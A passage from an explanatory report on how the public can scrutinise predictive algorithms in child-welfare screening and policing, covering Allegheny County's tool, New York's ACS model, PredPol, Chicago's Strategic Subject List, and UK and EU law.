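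Dropping the permanent records would not have closed the gap, though the argument for dropping them is strong. Among reports that listed at least five people, the tool recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of other households, a difference of 17.4 points. Without the records, the difference was still 15.6 points, so most of it must come from elsewhere in the data.

The researchers also came close to a paired test on disability. They found people whose records matched on everything the model considered except whether the alleged perpetrator had ever used the county's behavioural health services, which cover mental health and addiction. Those with that record scored up to three points higher. Three points can raise a score from 15, which leaves the decision to the screener, to 18, which triggers an investigation by default. The database covers public services, so a parent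 who pays for private therapy probably leaves no such record.

A more basic objection is that the tool predicts whether officials and a court will decide to remove a child, not whether the child will be harmed. The score can also affect that decision, because a high score makes an investigation more likely and an investigation can lead to removal. A family that the tool wrongly marks as dangerous may then appear in the data as a correct prediction.

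The ACLU asked the county for comments in January and February 2023 but had received none when it published. County officials told the Associated Press that they monitor the tool closely and have removed some variables, including welfare benefits and birth records.

### Screeners' decisions and the racial gap

The tool only advises, so its effect on families depends on what screeners do with its advice. Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues compared the county's decisions between 2016 and 2018 with those the tool would have produced on its own. They found that screeners had roughly halved the racial gap. In April 2022 county staff told them that the data contained errors, such as children who appeared under more than one identity number. The researchers repeated the work with corrected data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic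 Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The corrected shares of children selected for investigation were:

| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

The main finding still held after the correction, but the accuracy comparison reversed. The tool alone had seemed 4.5 points more accurate than the screeners with the old data, but it was 2 points less accurate with the new data. The researchers stopped drawing conclusions about which was more accurate.

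The comparison also exaggerates the difference between the screeners and the tool, because the tool would have investigated about 59% of Black and white children combined, while the screeners investigated about 47%. A stricter cut-off would probably have narrowed the tool's gap. At the threshold for mandatory investigation, the tool would have selected 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children, a gap of 11.7 points. At the screeners' rate of 47%, the tool's gap would probably be between 12 and 18 points, still well above the screeners' gap of 7.

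County officials called the original research "hypothetical" because workers can always override the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues make the same objection and argue that the right comparison is with screeners' decisions before they had the tool. By their estimate, reports involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving white children before the tool was introduced, and 6 points more likely when the risk scores were the same. The tool reduced the 11-point gap by 3.3 points. It also reduced the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, or nearly half.

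Both findings can be true. Suppose the tool rates 33% of Black families and 20% of white families as high risk, and screeners used to investigate 80% of those Black families but only 65% of those white families. A default that raises both rates to 85% adds 1.7 percentage points to the overall investigation rate for Black families and 4 points to the rate for white families. The gap narrows even though the tool marks a larger share of Black families as high risk. Rittenhouse and colleagues did find that the effect was concentrated among high-risk reports.

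Their estimate depends on nothing else having changed the gap when the tool arrived. They checked that investigation rates for Black and white children had followed similar trends beforehand, and the result barely changed when they left out the years before 2013. But the corrected figures in the table show a fall of only 0.7 points. Those figures count children, while Rittenhouse and colleagues count reports over a longer period, and neither paper can show which of these choices accounts for the difference. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a child-protection score, partly supports Rittenhouse and colleagues. It found that giving workers the score reduced unwarranted investigations of low-risk Black children compared with other children.

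A family learns little from this debate, whoever is right, because a mother cannot tell from a smaller average gap whether the tool scored her fairly.

### Screeners as stand-in auditors

Screeners might be able to audit the tool for families who cannot, because they use it directly and see many more results. Reliably detecting the difference between 33% and 20% takes about 177 households in each group, by the formula for comparing two groups' outcomes. Erin Dalton, the director of the county's Department of Human Services, says the office makes 14,000 to 16,000 screening decisions a year. About half of the reports involve a Black child, so the screeners together handle enough households for this comparison in less than two weeks.

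Screeners also seem able to recognise some mistakes. For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to show some incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined these cases and, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues' summary, found that screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong. The screeners could see the caller's allegation and the family's records, and presumably the score did not fit.

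Some screeners went further and investigated the tool itself. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes earlier research in which screeners, who had been told very little about the tool and found its behaviour surprising, made a collaborative "game" of working out how it operated. Twitter users did something similar with pictures of Obama and McConnell, but the screeners had to wait for real families' cases to test the tool and had no public audience for their results.

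There is a lot that screeners cannot see:

- They can look up a family's records but not the exact values that the model used, so their explanations of a high score are partly guesswork.
- They see one result for the household, and so cannot tell which child produced it.
- In high-risk and low-risk cases they see a label without a number.
- Before the tool arrived, they did not learn what happened to families after their recommendation. Without that information they cannot tell whether a high score was right.

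Direct users may also have little interest in auditing. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they attributed this to the algorithm's reliance on old records or its ignorance of the family's circumstances, and kept their own decision. They did not object to the tool in principle. Workers who explain away each disagreement have no reason to look for a pattern among them.

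Overriding a score can protect one family, but it does not inform the public. Outside researchers found the pattern in Allegheny County's overrides because they had the county's data. A screener's judgement can also be the problem, as the 11-point gap before the tool was introduced suggests, and families might reasonably prefer somebody else to represent them.

### What families and workers say when told

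Researchers have explained to families how such models work and then asked for their views. In *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*, Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues (2019) report on workshops they held in the United States in 2018 with 83 people, including families involved with child welfare, agency employees and service providers. Participants were uncomfortable with algorithmic decisions, largely because they already distrusted the child-welfare system. The researchers, who included Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, recommend more transparency and better communication. They worked with a child-welfare agency that was developing a model, and the workshop scenarios concerned particular design choices.

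In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) worked independently of any agency and asked whether anyone should use the models at all. They held seven online workshops with 35 people, mostly caseworkers and parents who had dealt with child protective services. Each workshop had ten minutes of explanation, then an hour of discussion and a 20-minute design exercise. Of the 32 participants who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, five agreed and eight were neutral. Twenty-six did not trust child protective services to make unbiased decisions, and one did.

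Many participants feared that the models would increase surveillance of poor and Black families. One parent said that people enrol in welfare to survive and are then stigmatised for it. Another said that parents hide their difficulties if a request for support might lead to an investigation. If that is common, a model that counts a family's use of public services could make families less safe by discouraging them from using those services. Some participants saw benefits, such as reducing individual workers' biases while larger reforms were under way.

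Participants also proposed using the same data to examine the agency. One participant, who had grown up in foster care and now ran a private agency, argued that six open cases on a family's record show that the system failed to help six times. Others wanted software that would advise teachers and doctors when not to report a family, or that would direct money and childcare to families without starting an investigation. If agencies kept the models, participants wanted the models to leave out postcodes and demographic data, include data about workers and the people who report families, and undergo regular checks for racial bias. Several preferred changes that need no model, such as better training for workers and cash for parents, and some wanted to abolish the child-welfare system.

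The caseworkers worried that if a child died after they had disagreed with the tool, managers could point to its warning and blame them. This is another reason to doubt that workers would audit the tool on families' behalf.

These views come from a small group of people, most of whom lived in New York or California. The researchers recruited them partly through an organisation for affected parents, excluded children, and spoke to few people who had grown up in foster care. A person the county had left in a dangerous home might worry more about reports it wrongly dismissed. But the participants, like the people who discussed the county's housing model, made useful criticisms after only a short explanation, and such criticism can change what goes into a model. In Los Angeles, the developers of Allegheny's tool left criminal history and postcodes out of a similar model because of community concerns,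 although they continued to use such data in the Pittsburgh area.

### Parents with disabilities

Most families do not get that explanation. Robin Frank, a lawyer in Pittsburgh who defends parents in family court, told the Associated Press in 2022 that many people did not know Allegheny County was using a tool. Two months after the AP published its article, Oregon dropped its own screening model over concerns about equity. Lawyers at the US Justice Department also cited the article when they began asking about Allegheny County.

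The Associated Press' *Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities* (2023) then described the case of Lauren and Andrew Hackney. Lauren has attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and Andrew has a comprehension disorder and nerve damage from a stroke. During a national shortage of baby formula, their daughter began refusing her bottles, and they took her to hospital on their doctor's advice. They believe hospital staff saw that she was dehydrated and malnourished and alerted child protective services. Officials took the girl into foster care, and she was still there more than a year later.

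The Hackneys suspected the tool had singled them out because of their disabilities. At various times it had considered diagnoses of mood disorders and schizophrenia, and whether anyone in the family received Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for people with disabilities. In October 2022 their lawyer filed a federal civil rights complaint questioning how the county had used the tool. The Justice Department was investigating whether the tool discriminated, and planned to interview the couple.

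But the Hackneys could not test their suspicion, because the county would not tell them their score. Even the maximum score of 20 could have influenced only the decision to investigate, since the officials who investigate and seek removal do not see the score. Even without the tool, a screener might well have sent someone to see a malnourished baby. Finding out whether disability made a difference would require calculating the family's score with and without the disability records, and only the county has the means to do that.

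The county defended its use of the data by telling the Associated Press that children with disabilities are more likely to suffer abuse or neglect, and that parents with disabilities may need extra support. It also said that it was unaware of any concerns about these variables from earlier evaluations or community feedback (Fortune, 2023). That is weak reassurance when families are not told which variables raised their score. Traci LaLiberte, an expert on child welfare and disability at the University of Minnesota, said there was no evidence that parents with disabilities harm their children at higher rates, although they are overrepresented in the system. A model trained to predict removal would learn to score these parents higher even if officials had removed their children out of prejudice.

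### New York City's ranking of open cases

In New York City, even the investigators and the quality-assurance staff who review their cases do not see the scores. The city's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) began using its model in May 2018 to select investigations for a second review. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2025) explains that the model runs on the tenth day of an investigation. It estimates how likely each child is to be the subject of a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse in the next 24 months, and ranks cases by the child at highest risk. The quality-assurance unit then reviews about 3,000 of the roughly 50,000 investigations a year.

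*The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (The Markup, 2025) draws on an internal technical audit of a model used by New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS), which the site obtained through a public records request. The model scores families on 279 variables, including their neighbourhood, the mother's age, the number of siblings and the caretaker's physical and mental health. The city had listed the model in its yearly reports on algorithmic tools, but several lawyers, advocates and parents first heard of it from The Markup. Nila Natarajan, whose organisation defends parents in Brooklyn's family court, said that nothing in the evidence ACS hands over in its cases indicates that it used the tool.

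Karlena Hamblin, a Black mother in Brooklyn, grew up in foster care and has a history of mental illness. ACS began watching her when she was three months pregnant with her daughter. She wondered whether the model had played a part, but she will probably never know, because ACS does not tell families, their lawyers or its own caseworkers when the model selects a case. Allegheny's screeners can at least notice a strange score and try, as a game, to explain it.

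The internal audit found that the training data probably contained "implicit and systemic biases", and that variables such as geography could partly stand in for race, which the model does not use directly. Outsiders would have looked for these problems too. The audit also concluded that the model predicted harm in past cases better than the agency's older criteria, such as whether the child was under one year old. ACS says it checks whether the model performs similarly for all racial and ethnic groups.

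The audit also conceded that the model's predictions are more often wrong than right. This is hard to avoid when severe harm is rare. If fewer than 1,500 of the 50,000 investigations (3%) involved a child who later suffered such harm, most of the 3,000 selected cases would be false alarms even if the model ranked every case perfectly. Whether these false alarms matter depends on what the extra review does to a family. The senior specialists may tell investigators to interview relatives or other people who know the family, or to consult the agency's lawyers.

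ACS told The Markup that it had not studied how the review affects case outcomes, including whether a child is removed, because such an experiment was not feasible. But the agency may be able to study this without an experiment, using data it already has. The unit reviews cases from the top of a ranking until it runs out of capacity, so the last cases it selects should closely resemble the first ones it passes over. Comparing later removals in the two groups would give a reasonable estimate of the review's effect.

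According to the news site Defector, ACS still maintained in 2026 that its algorithms needed no public oversight because they only choose cases for employees to review and do not make final decisions.

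## Predictive policing: forecasts the public learns of by leaks and records requests

A mother under investigation in New York knows that the child-welfare agency is watching her, even if she cannot find out whether a model played a part. People affected by predictive policing often know less. The software forecasts crime from police records, and the result is usually a patrol car on a street that police already patrol heavily.

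Place-based tools forecast where and when crimes will happen. One of the most widely used was PredPol, which professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, derived from a model of earthquake aftershocks. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) explains that a police department gives PredPol a feed of crime reports and chooses which crimes to predict. The software uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. For each shift, it marks 500-by-500-foot boxes on a map, and the company advised officers to spend their free time in them. Officials in some cities said officers often drove to a box and did their paperwork there.

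Person-based tools score individuals. Chicago's Strategic Subject List estimated how likely someone was to shoot or be shot, mainly from records of arrests and of crimes in which the person was the victim. Most people with a score noticed nothing, but the police visited a few. In 2013 a commander came to warn Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man, not to commit any more crimes. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, write that he had no violent criminal record and no recent contact with the police.

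McDaniel learned that he was on a list, but people stopped in an area covered by a forecast may not find out whether it played a part. In February 2019, a Los Angeles officer stopped Corey Moses, a Black man, for smoking near a train station while a PredPol forecast covered the spot. The officer found a warrant for an unpaid fine and jailed him overnight. The police did not answer when The Markup asked whether the forecast had brought the officer there. A lawyer would probably have struggled to find out too. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers said that nobody tells its members when prediction software leads to charges, and a prosecutors' association that polled some of its members found none who had heard of the software playing a part in a case.

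### Why recorded crime is a poor check

Checking whether crime turns up where the software predicted it is an unreliable test, because police record more crime where they patrol more. If a forecast sends more patrols to an area, police may record more crime there, which can make the forecast look right.

Lum and Isaac demonstrated this with drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, a set of invented residents who match the city's real demographics. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but two mostly non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

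The researchers then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police's drug records for every day of 2011. It would have directed police to Black residents at about twice the rate for white residents, although estimated drug use was similar. In a second run, they assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, and added those crimes to the records used for the next day's forecast. The algorithm increasingly concentrated its predictions of crime in the places it had already chosen.

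To see how the feedback works, suppose two districts have the same amount of drug crime, but police record 30 offences a month in the first and 20 in the second because they patrol the first more. The software picks the first district for extra patrols, which find 20% more offences. Police now record 36 offences a month there and still 20 in the second, so the gap has grown from 10 to 16 even though the amount of crime hasn't changed.

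The 20% was an assumption, and PredPol objected to the use of drug crime. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told Mic in *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that the company did not predict drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that she and Isaac chose drug crime because an independent survey existed to compare it with. She argued that any records with uneven coverage would cause the same problem. She is right about the mechanism, but drug crime is probably close to the worst case, because officers discover much of it themselves. Extra patrols would add far fewer burglaries to the records, because police usually learn of those from victims.

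Victims' reports are uneven too. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics found that people reported 40% of violent crimes and less than a third of property crimes to the police in 2020. White victims of violent crime have repeatedly been less likely to report it than Black or Latino victims.

Patrols can also make a correct forecast look wrong, because officers sent to a box may deter the robbery predicted there. A randomised trial avoids part of this problem by comparing patrols that follow the software with patrols that follow a human analyst. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* reports that the software predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as a dedicated analyst, and that patrols using its forecasts reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols using the analyst's predictions had no significant effect. This is serious evidence for the software, although PredPol's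 founders were among the researchers.

The founders also studied arrests in Los Angeles. The Markup's *Does Predictive Police Technology Contribute to Bias?* (2020) reports that members of minority groups were arrested at about the same rate whether the software or analysts made the predictions, but that officers made more arrests in the software's hotspots. The researchers acknowledged that they could not determine from their findings whether the arrests themselves were biased. Residents cannot run trials like these because they do not decide where the police go.

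### PredPol's unsecured server

Outsiders first obtained PredPol's real forecasts through a security lapse. A page on the Los Angeles police website linked to cloud storage that PredPol had left without a password. The technology site Gizmodo found it, and reporters downloaded more than seven million predictions, including forecasts of protests in Bahrain and oil theft in Venezuela. The Markup and Gizmodo narrowed these to 5.9 million predictions for 38 US police agencies (The Markup, 2021). They kept only agencies with at least six months of data and removed predictions from outside the dates when an agency was using the software.

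The reporters matched each prediction's coordinates to a census block group, which usually has 600 to 3,000 residents. They ranked each jurisdiction's block groups by number of predictions and compared the top and bottom 5% with the jurisdiction as a whole. The table gives the number of jurisdictions, out of 38, in which each demographic group's share of the population was higher in those block groups than overall.

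| Group | Most-targeted areas | Least-targeted areas |
|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 25 | 6 |
| Latino residents | 21 | 7 |
| White residents | 8 | 28 |

Households with incomes below $45,000 were overrepresented in the most-targeted areas of 27 jurisdictions.

The pattern is weaker across whole cities than at these extremes. The median correlation between an area's number of predictions and the Black share of its population was only 0.16, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For the white share, it was −0.26. Ten jurisdictions did not follow the trend. In Farmers Branch, Texas, for example, many boxes fell on shopping-centre car parks in richer, whiter neighbourhoods.

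However, a block group is much larger than a PredPol box, so the comparison may miss some of the disparity. The reporters could look at individual blocks in 135 block groups where the population had changed little since the 2010 census. In 89 of them, the targeted blocks had a higher concentration of Black and Latino residents than the block group around them.

PredPol, which had renamed itself Geolitica, dismissed the predictions as reports "found on the internet" but accepted that they appeared to be its own. MacDonald called the data erroneous, partly because it included predictions from after some contracts had ended, but the reporters had already removed those predictions. He also complained that Jacksonville, Texas, had set up too many shifts and received duplicate predictions. The duplicates may explain why one area there, with 1,810 residents, had 12,187 predictions in under two years,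 but they don't explain the pattern in the other 37 jurisdictions.

MacDonald's main defence was that some neighbourhoods got more boxes because people there reported more crime. The census comparison is evidence of disparate impact, but it cannot rule out his explanation or prove the forecasts wrong, because it does not measure how much crime each area had. However, PredPol's founders had also found a similar disparity. In a 2018 paper, they calculated that the algorithm would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents. They devised a version that spread patrols more evenly but was less accurate. MacDonald said the company did not adopt it because it would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

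The leak also let reporters check the company's statements about drug crime. Four agencies had used PredPol to predict it. MacDonald now said the company advised against this but departments made their own decisions. The police chief of Piscataway, New Jersey, one of the four, did not recall any such advice.

Few residents could have asked about the forecasts. Advocates in at least six cities told The Markup they had not known that their police used PredPol. Kenneth Brown, a pastor who had chaired a task force on diversity and inclusion in Haverhill, Massachusetts, said the software had never come up in its meetings.

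The server did not show what officers did with the forecasts. The reporters filed more than 100 public records requests and asked agencies for "dosage" data, PredPol's term for records of when officers visited each box and how long they stayed. Nearly every agency refused. Eleven agencies provided arrest records, and in those places the arrest rate in a predicted area was the same on days with a PredPol prediction as on days without one.

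### Accuracy in Plainfield, New Jersey

Plainfield was the only city to provide more than a few days of patrol records. The records showed so few visits to PredPol's boxes that the reporters first assumed the data was incomplete. Officials then explained that the police had bought the software but rarely, if ever, used it to direct patrols. This made it possible to test the forecasts, because officers could not have deterred crimes in boxes they never visited.

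The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) covers 25 February to 18 December 2018, when the software made 23,760 predictions, or 80 a day. The analysis excluded 129 predictions because officers had been in the predicted boxes at the relevant time, which left 23,631 to test. A prediction counted as correct if someone reported a crime of the predicted type in the predicted box during the predicted shift. Each shift lasted more than 11 hours. The reporters enlarged the boxes to 600 feet by 600 feet to allow for imprecise addresses.

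| Crime | Predictions | Share correct | Reported crimes | Crimes predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery or aggravated assault | 5,722 | 0.6% | 139 | 20 (14%) |
| Burglary | about 10,100 | 0.1% | 116 | 8 (7%) |

The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) stresses that the software was right less than 1% of the time, which is accurate but makes the forecasts look worse than they were. Plainfield had only 336 reported crimes of the types the software predicted, or about one a day, so nearly all of the software's 80 daily predictions had to be wrong. Even if each crime had matched exactly one prediction, the success rate would have been only 1.4%.

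A more informative measure is the share of crimes the software predicted, compared with the share that randomly placed boxes would have predicted. The software predicted 34 of the 336 crimes, or 10%. On average, about nine boxes for robbery and assault were active at any moment, together covering at most 2% of Plainfield's roughly six square miles. Randomly placed boxes would therefore have predicted about 2% of robberies and assaults, while the software predicted 14%. For burglary, random placement would have predicted about 3%, and the software predicted about 7%. The Markup judges the software slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map", which is fair for burglary but too harsh for robbery and assault.

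Chance is a low standard, however, because crime clusters in a few places that local officers already know. Ana Lalley, the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote that many of her officers believed they could make similar predictions from experience. Nobody recorded what Plainfield's officers would have predicted, so the forecasts cannot be compared with theirs. The forecasts were also too vague to be much use. Only about one in 180 robbery or assault predictions was correct, and even a correct one covered an 11-hour shift, while officers' recorded visits lasted about 20 minutes.

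Captain David Guarino of the Plainfield police told The Markup of Geolitica's software, "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all." The department's contract listed a fee of $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for a second. Geolitica, which was already preparing to close at the end of 2023, did not respond to the findings. SoundThinking, another police technology company, hired Geolitica's engineers but said it had not bought the prediction code.

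The forecasts may have been better in Los Angeles, since Plainfield has about 54,000 people and the company had warned Elgin that its software might not work well where there was little crime. This would be difficult to check, because the test worked in Plainfield only because the police ignored the software. In a city where officers visited most of the boxes, few unvisited ones would be left to check.

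### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Chicago police had scores for hundreds of thousands of people. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) explains that the department began using the models that produced these scores in 2012. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built them to estimate who would become the victim or the offender in a shooting over the next 18 months. The models scored everyone arrested in the previous four years, even for minor, non-violent offences, but left out shooting victims who had never been arrested.

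The version the city later published as *Strategic Subject List* scores people from 0 to 500 using eight attributes. These attributes include age at the latest arrest, arrests for violence, and how many times the person has been shot or assaulted, but not race or sex.

Every police officer could look up the scores. According to View from the Ground's *Chicago's Criminal Justice Playbook*, the scores also appeared on the computers in police cars during stops. The people scored usually found out only if they received a "custom notification", a visit in which police warned them of the penalties for further crime and were supposed to offer help. *How Strategic Is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?*, by the non-profit research group Upturn, reports just over 1,400 of these visits between 2013 and 2016. Nearly 400,000 people had scores, so at most about one in 280 could have learned of the list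 this way.

A police visit could itself be dangerous. McDaniel's neighbours saw the police at his home and thought he was an informer. He was later shot twice, according to Techdirt's *How Predictive Policing Got A Chicago Man Shot Twice*.

Journalists spent years trying to obtain the list. AlterNet's *Algorithms and Future Crimes* (2014) reported that the police blocked an early public records request by the technology site The Verge. In *Algorithm that determines who ends up on the strategic subjects list*, the journalist Brandon Smith had to ask for eleven kinds of record, and few residents would know to request them all. They included the algorithm, its variables, the contracts, and records of whether the first 5,000 people on the list had later faced new charges.

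In 2017 the Chicago Sun-Times won a long legal fight and obtained the scores and the underlying data, with names removed. But the police would not say how much weight each factor carried, according to the Associated Press's *Chicago police department defends use of watch list* (2017). The Sun-Times, Smith and two other journalists then sued for the algorithm itself, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Civil Society Journalism* (2017).

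### What outsiders found in the Chicago data

Analysts could estimate the weights without the algorithm because they had both the inputs and the scores. Upturn found that age accounted for about 89% of the variation in scores. The New York Times estimated that each additional decade of age lowered a person's score by about 41 points, and each assault or battery they had suffered raised it by 34. A 20-year-old who had never hurt anyone but had been attacked twice would therefore score about 109 points higher than an otherwise similar 30-year-old who had never been attacked.

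The data also showed that the list was longer than police had suggested. Police had spoken of about 1,400 people who drove the city's gun violence, but 287,404 people had scores above 250, the level at which a police spokesman said individuals came "on our radar". The Sun-Times found that 20 of the 153 people with the highest risk had never been arrested for a gun or violent crime. Of those with the highest scores, 85% were Black men.

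Outsiders could misread the data because it came with little explanation. Upturn counted more than 127,000 people who had never been arrested or shot, but the inspector general says that everyone with a score had been arrested. The most likely reason is that the arrest columns covered only violence, drugs and weapons, so someone arrested for another offence would have had zeros in all of them.

Even so, the release helped people study the police's unpublished database of gang members as well as the scores. The list had a column for gang affiliation, which the Policing in Chicago Research Group's *Chicago Gang Database* (2017) used to investigate the database.

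*Predictions Put Into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), a separate evaluation of whether the list reduced violence, compared the 426 people on the 2013 list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggest that some officers may have used the list to find suspects. If so, arrests are as poor a check on person-based scores as on PredPol's boxes, because an arrest prompted by the list would look like a successful prediction. Upturn's article on the heat list, *In 3 Years, Chicago Police Have Tripled Their Use of a Secret*, recommends other evidence, such as surveys of victims and records of treatment for gunshot wounds.

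The police replied that they had replaced the version the study evaluated. The inspector general later found that nobody had evaluated the second through fifth versions.

### The inspector general's review

The inspector general's office could question staff and inspect internal systems, and it found problems that no one on the list could have discovered. The police did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. Some records lacked the person's age at their latest arrest, a factor that strongly affected the score, and others listed crimes dated after the person's death. An arrest could raise a score even if a court acquitted the person.

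Officers also misunderstood the list. One district commander estimated that about 95% of the people on it were gang members or associates, but the police had confirmed only 16.3% as members. Senior staff told the inspectors that no outside agency could see the scores, but the county sheriff's office had access under a 2015 agreement.

By August 2019, seven years after the programme began, the university researchers who built the model had still not given it to the police. The department sent the researchers data and got scores back. It may therefore not have had the algorithm to release in response to a records request.

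The police shut the programme down on 1 November 2019, a month after the last of its federal grants expired. The grants had paid $3.8 million for its development, and the department had no plan for continuing without them. The loss of funding therefore seems a more likely reason for the shutdown than public criticism. The inspector general did not publish the findings until January 2020.

### The police case for secrecy

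The sheriff's office in Calcasieu Parish, Louisiana, would not confirm that it used PredPol. Robert McCorquodale, the lawyer who handled its records requests, cited public safety and officer safety, and said he would not want criminals to outwit the software.

This is a good reason to withhold tomorrow's forecasts, since a burglar who knew where the boxes were could go somewhere else. But auditors need last year's forecasts, which are of little use to a burglar. The argument also doesn't justify hiding whether an agency uses the software. PredPol had published its algorithm in a scientific journal and still found dozens of customers.

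When the police score people, secrecy has a different purpose, which is to protect everyone on the list from the suspicion that McDaniel faced. That is a reason to remove names from published data, as Chicago did, but not to refuse to tell people their own scores. Like Allegheny County's housing model, the Chicago model used existing records, so people could do little to cheat it. They might have tried to lower their scores by avoiding arrest, but the police should have wanted that.

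The police also lose something by keeping these systems secret. Bryan's *CPD's 'Heat List' Should Be More Transparent, Police Researcher Says* reported that Andrew Papachristos, a sociologist whose research helped inspire the Chicago list, argued that nobody could tell what was working until the police disclosed how people got onto it and what officers did with the information. Disputes over records continue in Chicago. Loevy & Loevy's *Lucy Parsons Labs Sues City of Chicago for Software Contracts* (2025) announced a lawsuit over the city's refusal to release contracts and other records about another police program.

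### Residents' own investigations

Some community groups have sought the records themselves. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition sued the Los Angeles police in 2018 for documents about their predictive programmes. One of these, LASER, gave people points for things such as gang membership and contacts with the police, and officers used the totals to identify "chronic offenders". The coalition published what it learned and campaigned against LASER and PredPol.

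The police ended LASER in 2019 and stopped using PredPol in 2020. They said they dropped PredPol to save money, but by then the coalition had protested at a police commission meeting and the department's inspector general had been unable to determine whether the software worked. It is impossible to say how much each contributed to the decision.

A group can't request records about a system until it suspects the system exists. Researchers at the University of Washington developed the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit with the ACLU of Washington and community organisations to help at this earlier stage. It includes a flowchart for recognising surveillance tools and automated decision systems, and questions residents can ask officials. A task force like the one in Haverhill could have used it to ask the police whether they bought crime forecasts. The toolkit cannot make officials answer, though, and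 Calcasieu Parish would presumably have refused.

### Britain and the European Union

In the United Kingdom, campaigners have also had to piece together which predictive tools the police use. Amnesty International reported in February 2025 that almost three-quarters of UK police forces had used them. It counted 32 forces with place-based systems and 11 with systems that assess individuals, and called for a ban because the underlying data reflects racially biased policing. The National Police Chiefs' Council defended concentrating officers where people report the most crime. PredPol gave the same defence, and testing it requires a measure of crime that does not depend on police records.

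Two months later, the civil-liberties group Statewatch published documents about a Ministry of Justice study after obtaining them through freedom of information requests. The ministry first called the study the Homicide Prediction Project, then renamed it "Sharing data to improve risk assessment". Statewatch said the data covered people without convictions, including victims of domestic abuse. The ministry said it was using only data on convicted offenders, and only for research. People could file a subject access request to find out whether the study included them, but UK law lets the authorities withhold data where disclosure would obstruct the prevention or investigation of crime.

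Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of their personality. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The Act imposes separate duties on other police software.

A list like Chicago's, which scored people who were not suspected of any particular crime, seems to be what the ban is aimed at. But a force could argue that the word "solely" exempts it because its officers also weigh other information before they act, and someone who does not know they have a score cannot challenge that claim. The ban also covers only predictions about people, so software like PredPol, which rates places, generally remains legal in the EU.

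## Notice, registers and released models: attempts to open closed systems

The public learned about PredPol's forecasts because the company left its data unprotected, and about Chicago's scores because a newspaper won a long legal fight. Several laws aim to make openness depend less on luck and persistence by requiring organisations to tell people that an algorithm is involved, explain its decisions or list it in a public register. A few public bodies have also let outsiders examine a model or its data, though not always willingly.

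These remedies remove different barriers. If a benefits agency tells a claimant that it gives her a fraud score, she knows the system exists, but she still cannot submit a test case or compare her score with anyone else's.

### Who knows that AI is in use

In November 2024 the research organisation NatCen surveyed 3,513 UK adults for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Say (2025) reports in *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI* that 93% had heard of driverless cars and 90% of facial recognition in policing, but only 18% knew of AI's use in welfare benefits. According to NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, the sample came from a panel whose members are selected at random. The margin of error around the 18% is therefore only one or two percentage points.

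Publicity probably explains much of the difference. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) notes that the media cover police facial recognition widely, while systems already used to assess benefit claims, loans or cancer risk are less visible. Benefit claimants may know more than the general public, but even a claimant who has heard that some agencies use AI may not know that a model flagged her own claim.

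### The right to an explanation

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was good. Like the people who complained about the Apple Card, she had reason to expect a better result.

She relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law by neither giving her this information nor properly explaining why it could not. The court that had to enforce this decision then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the company had to do in practice.

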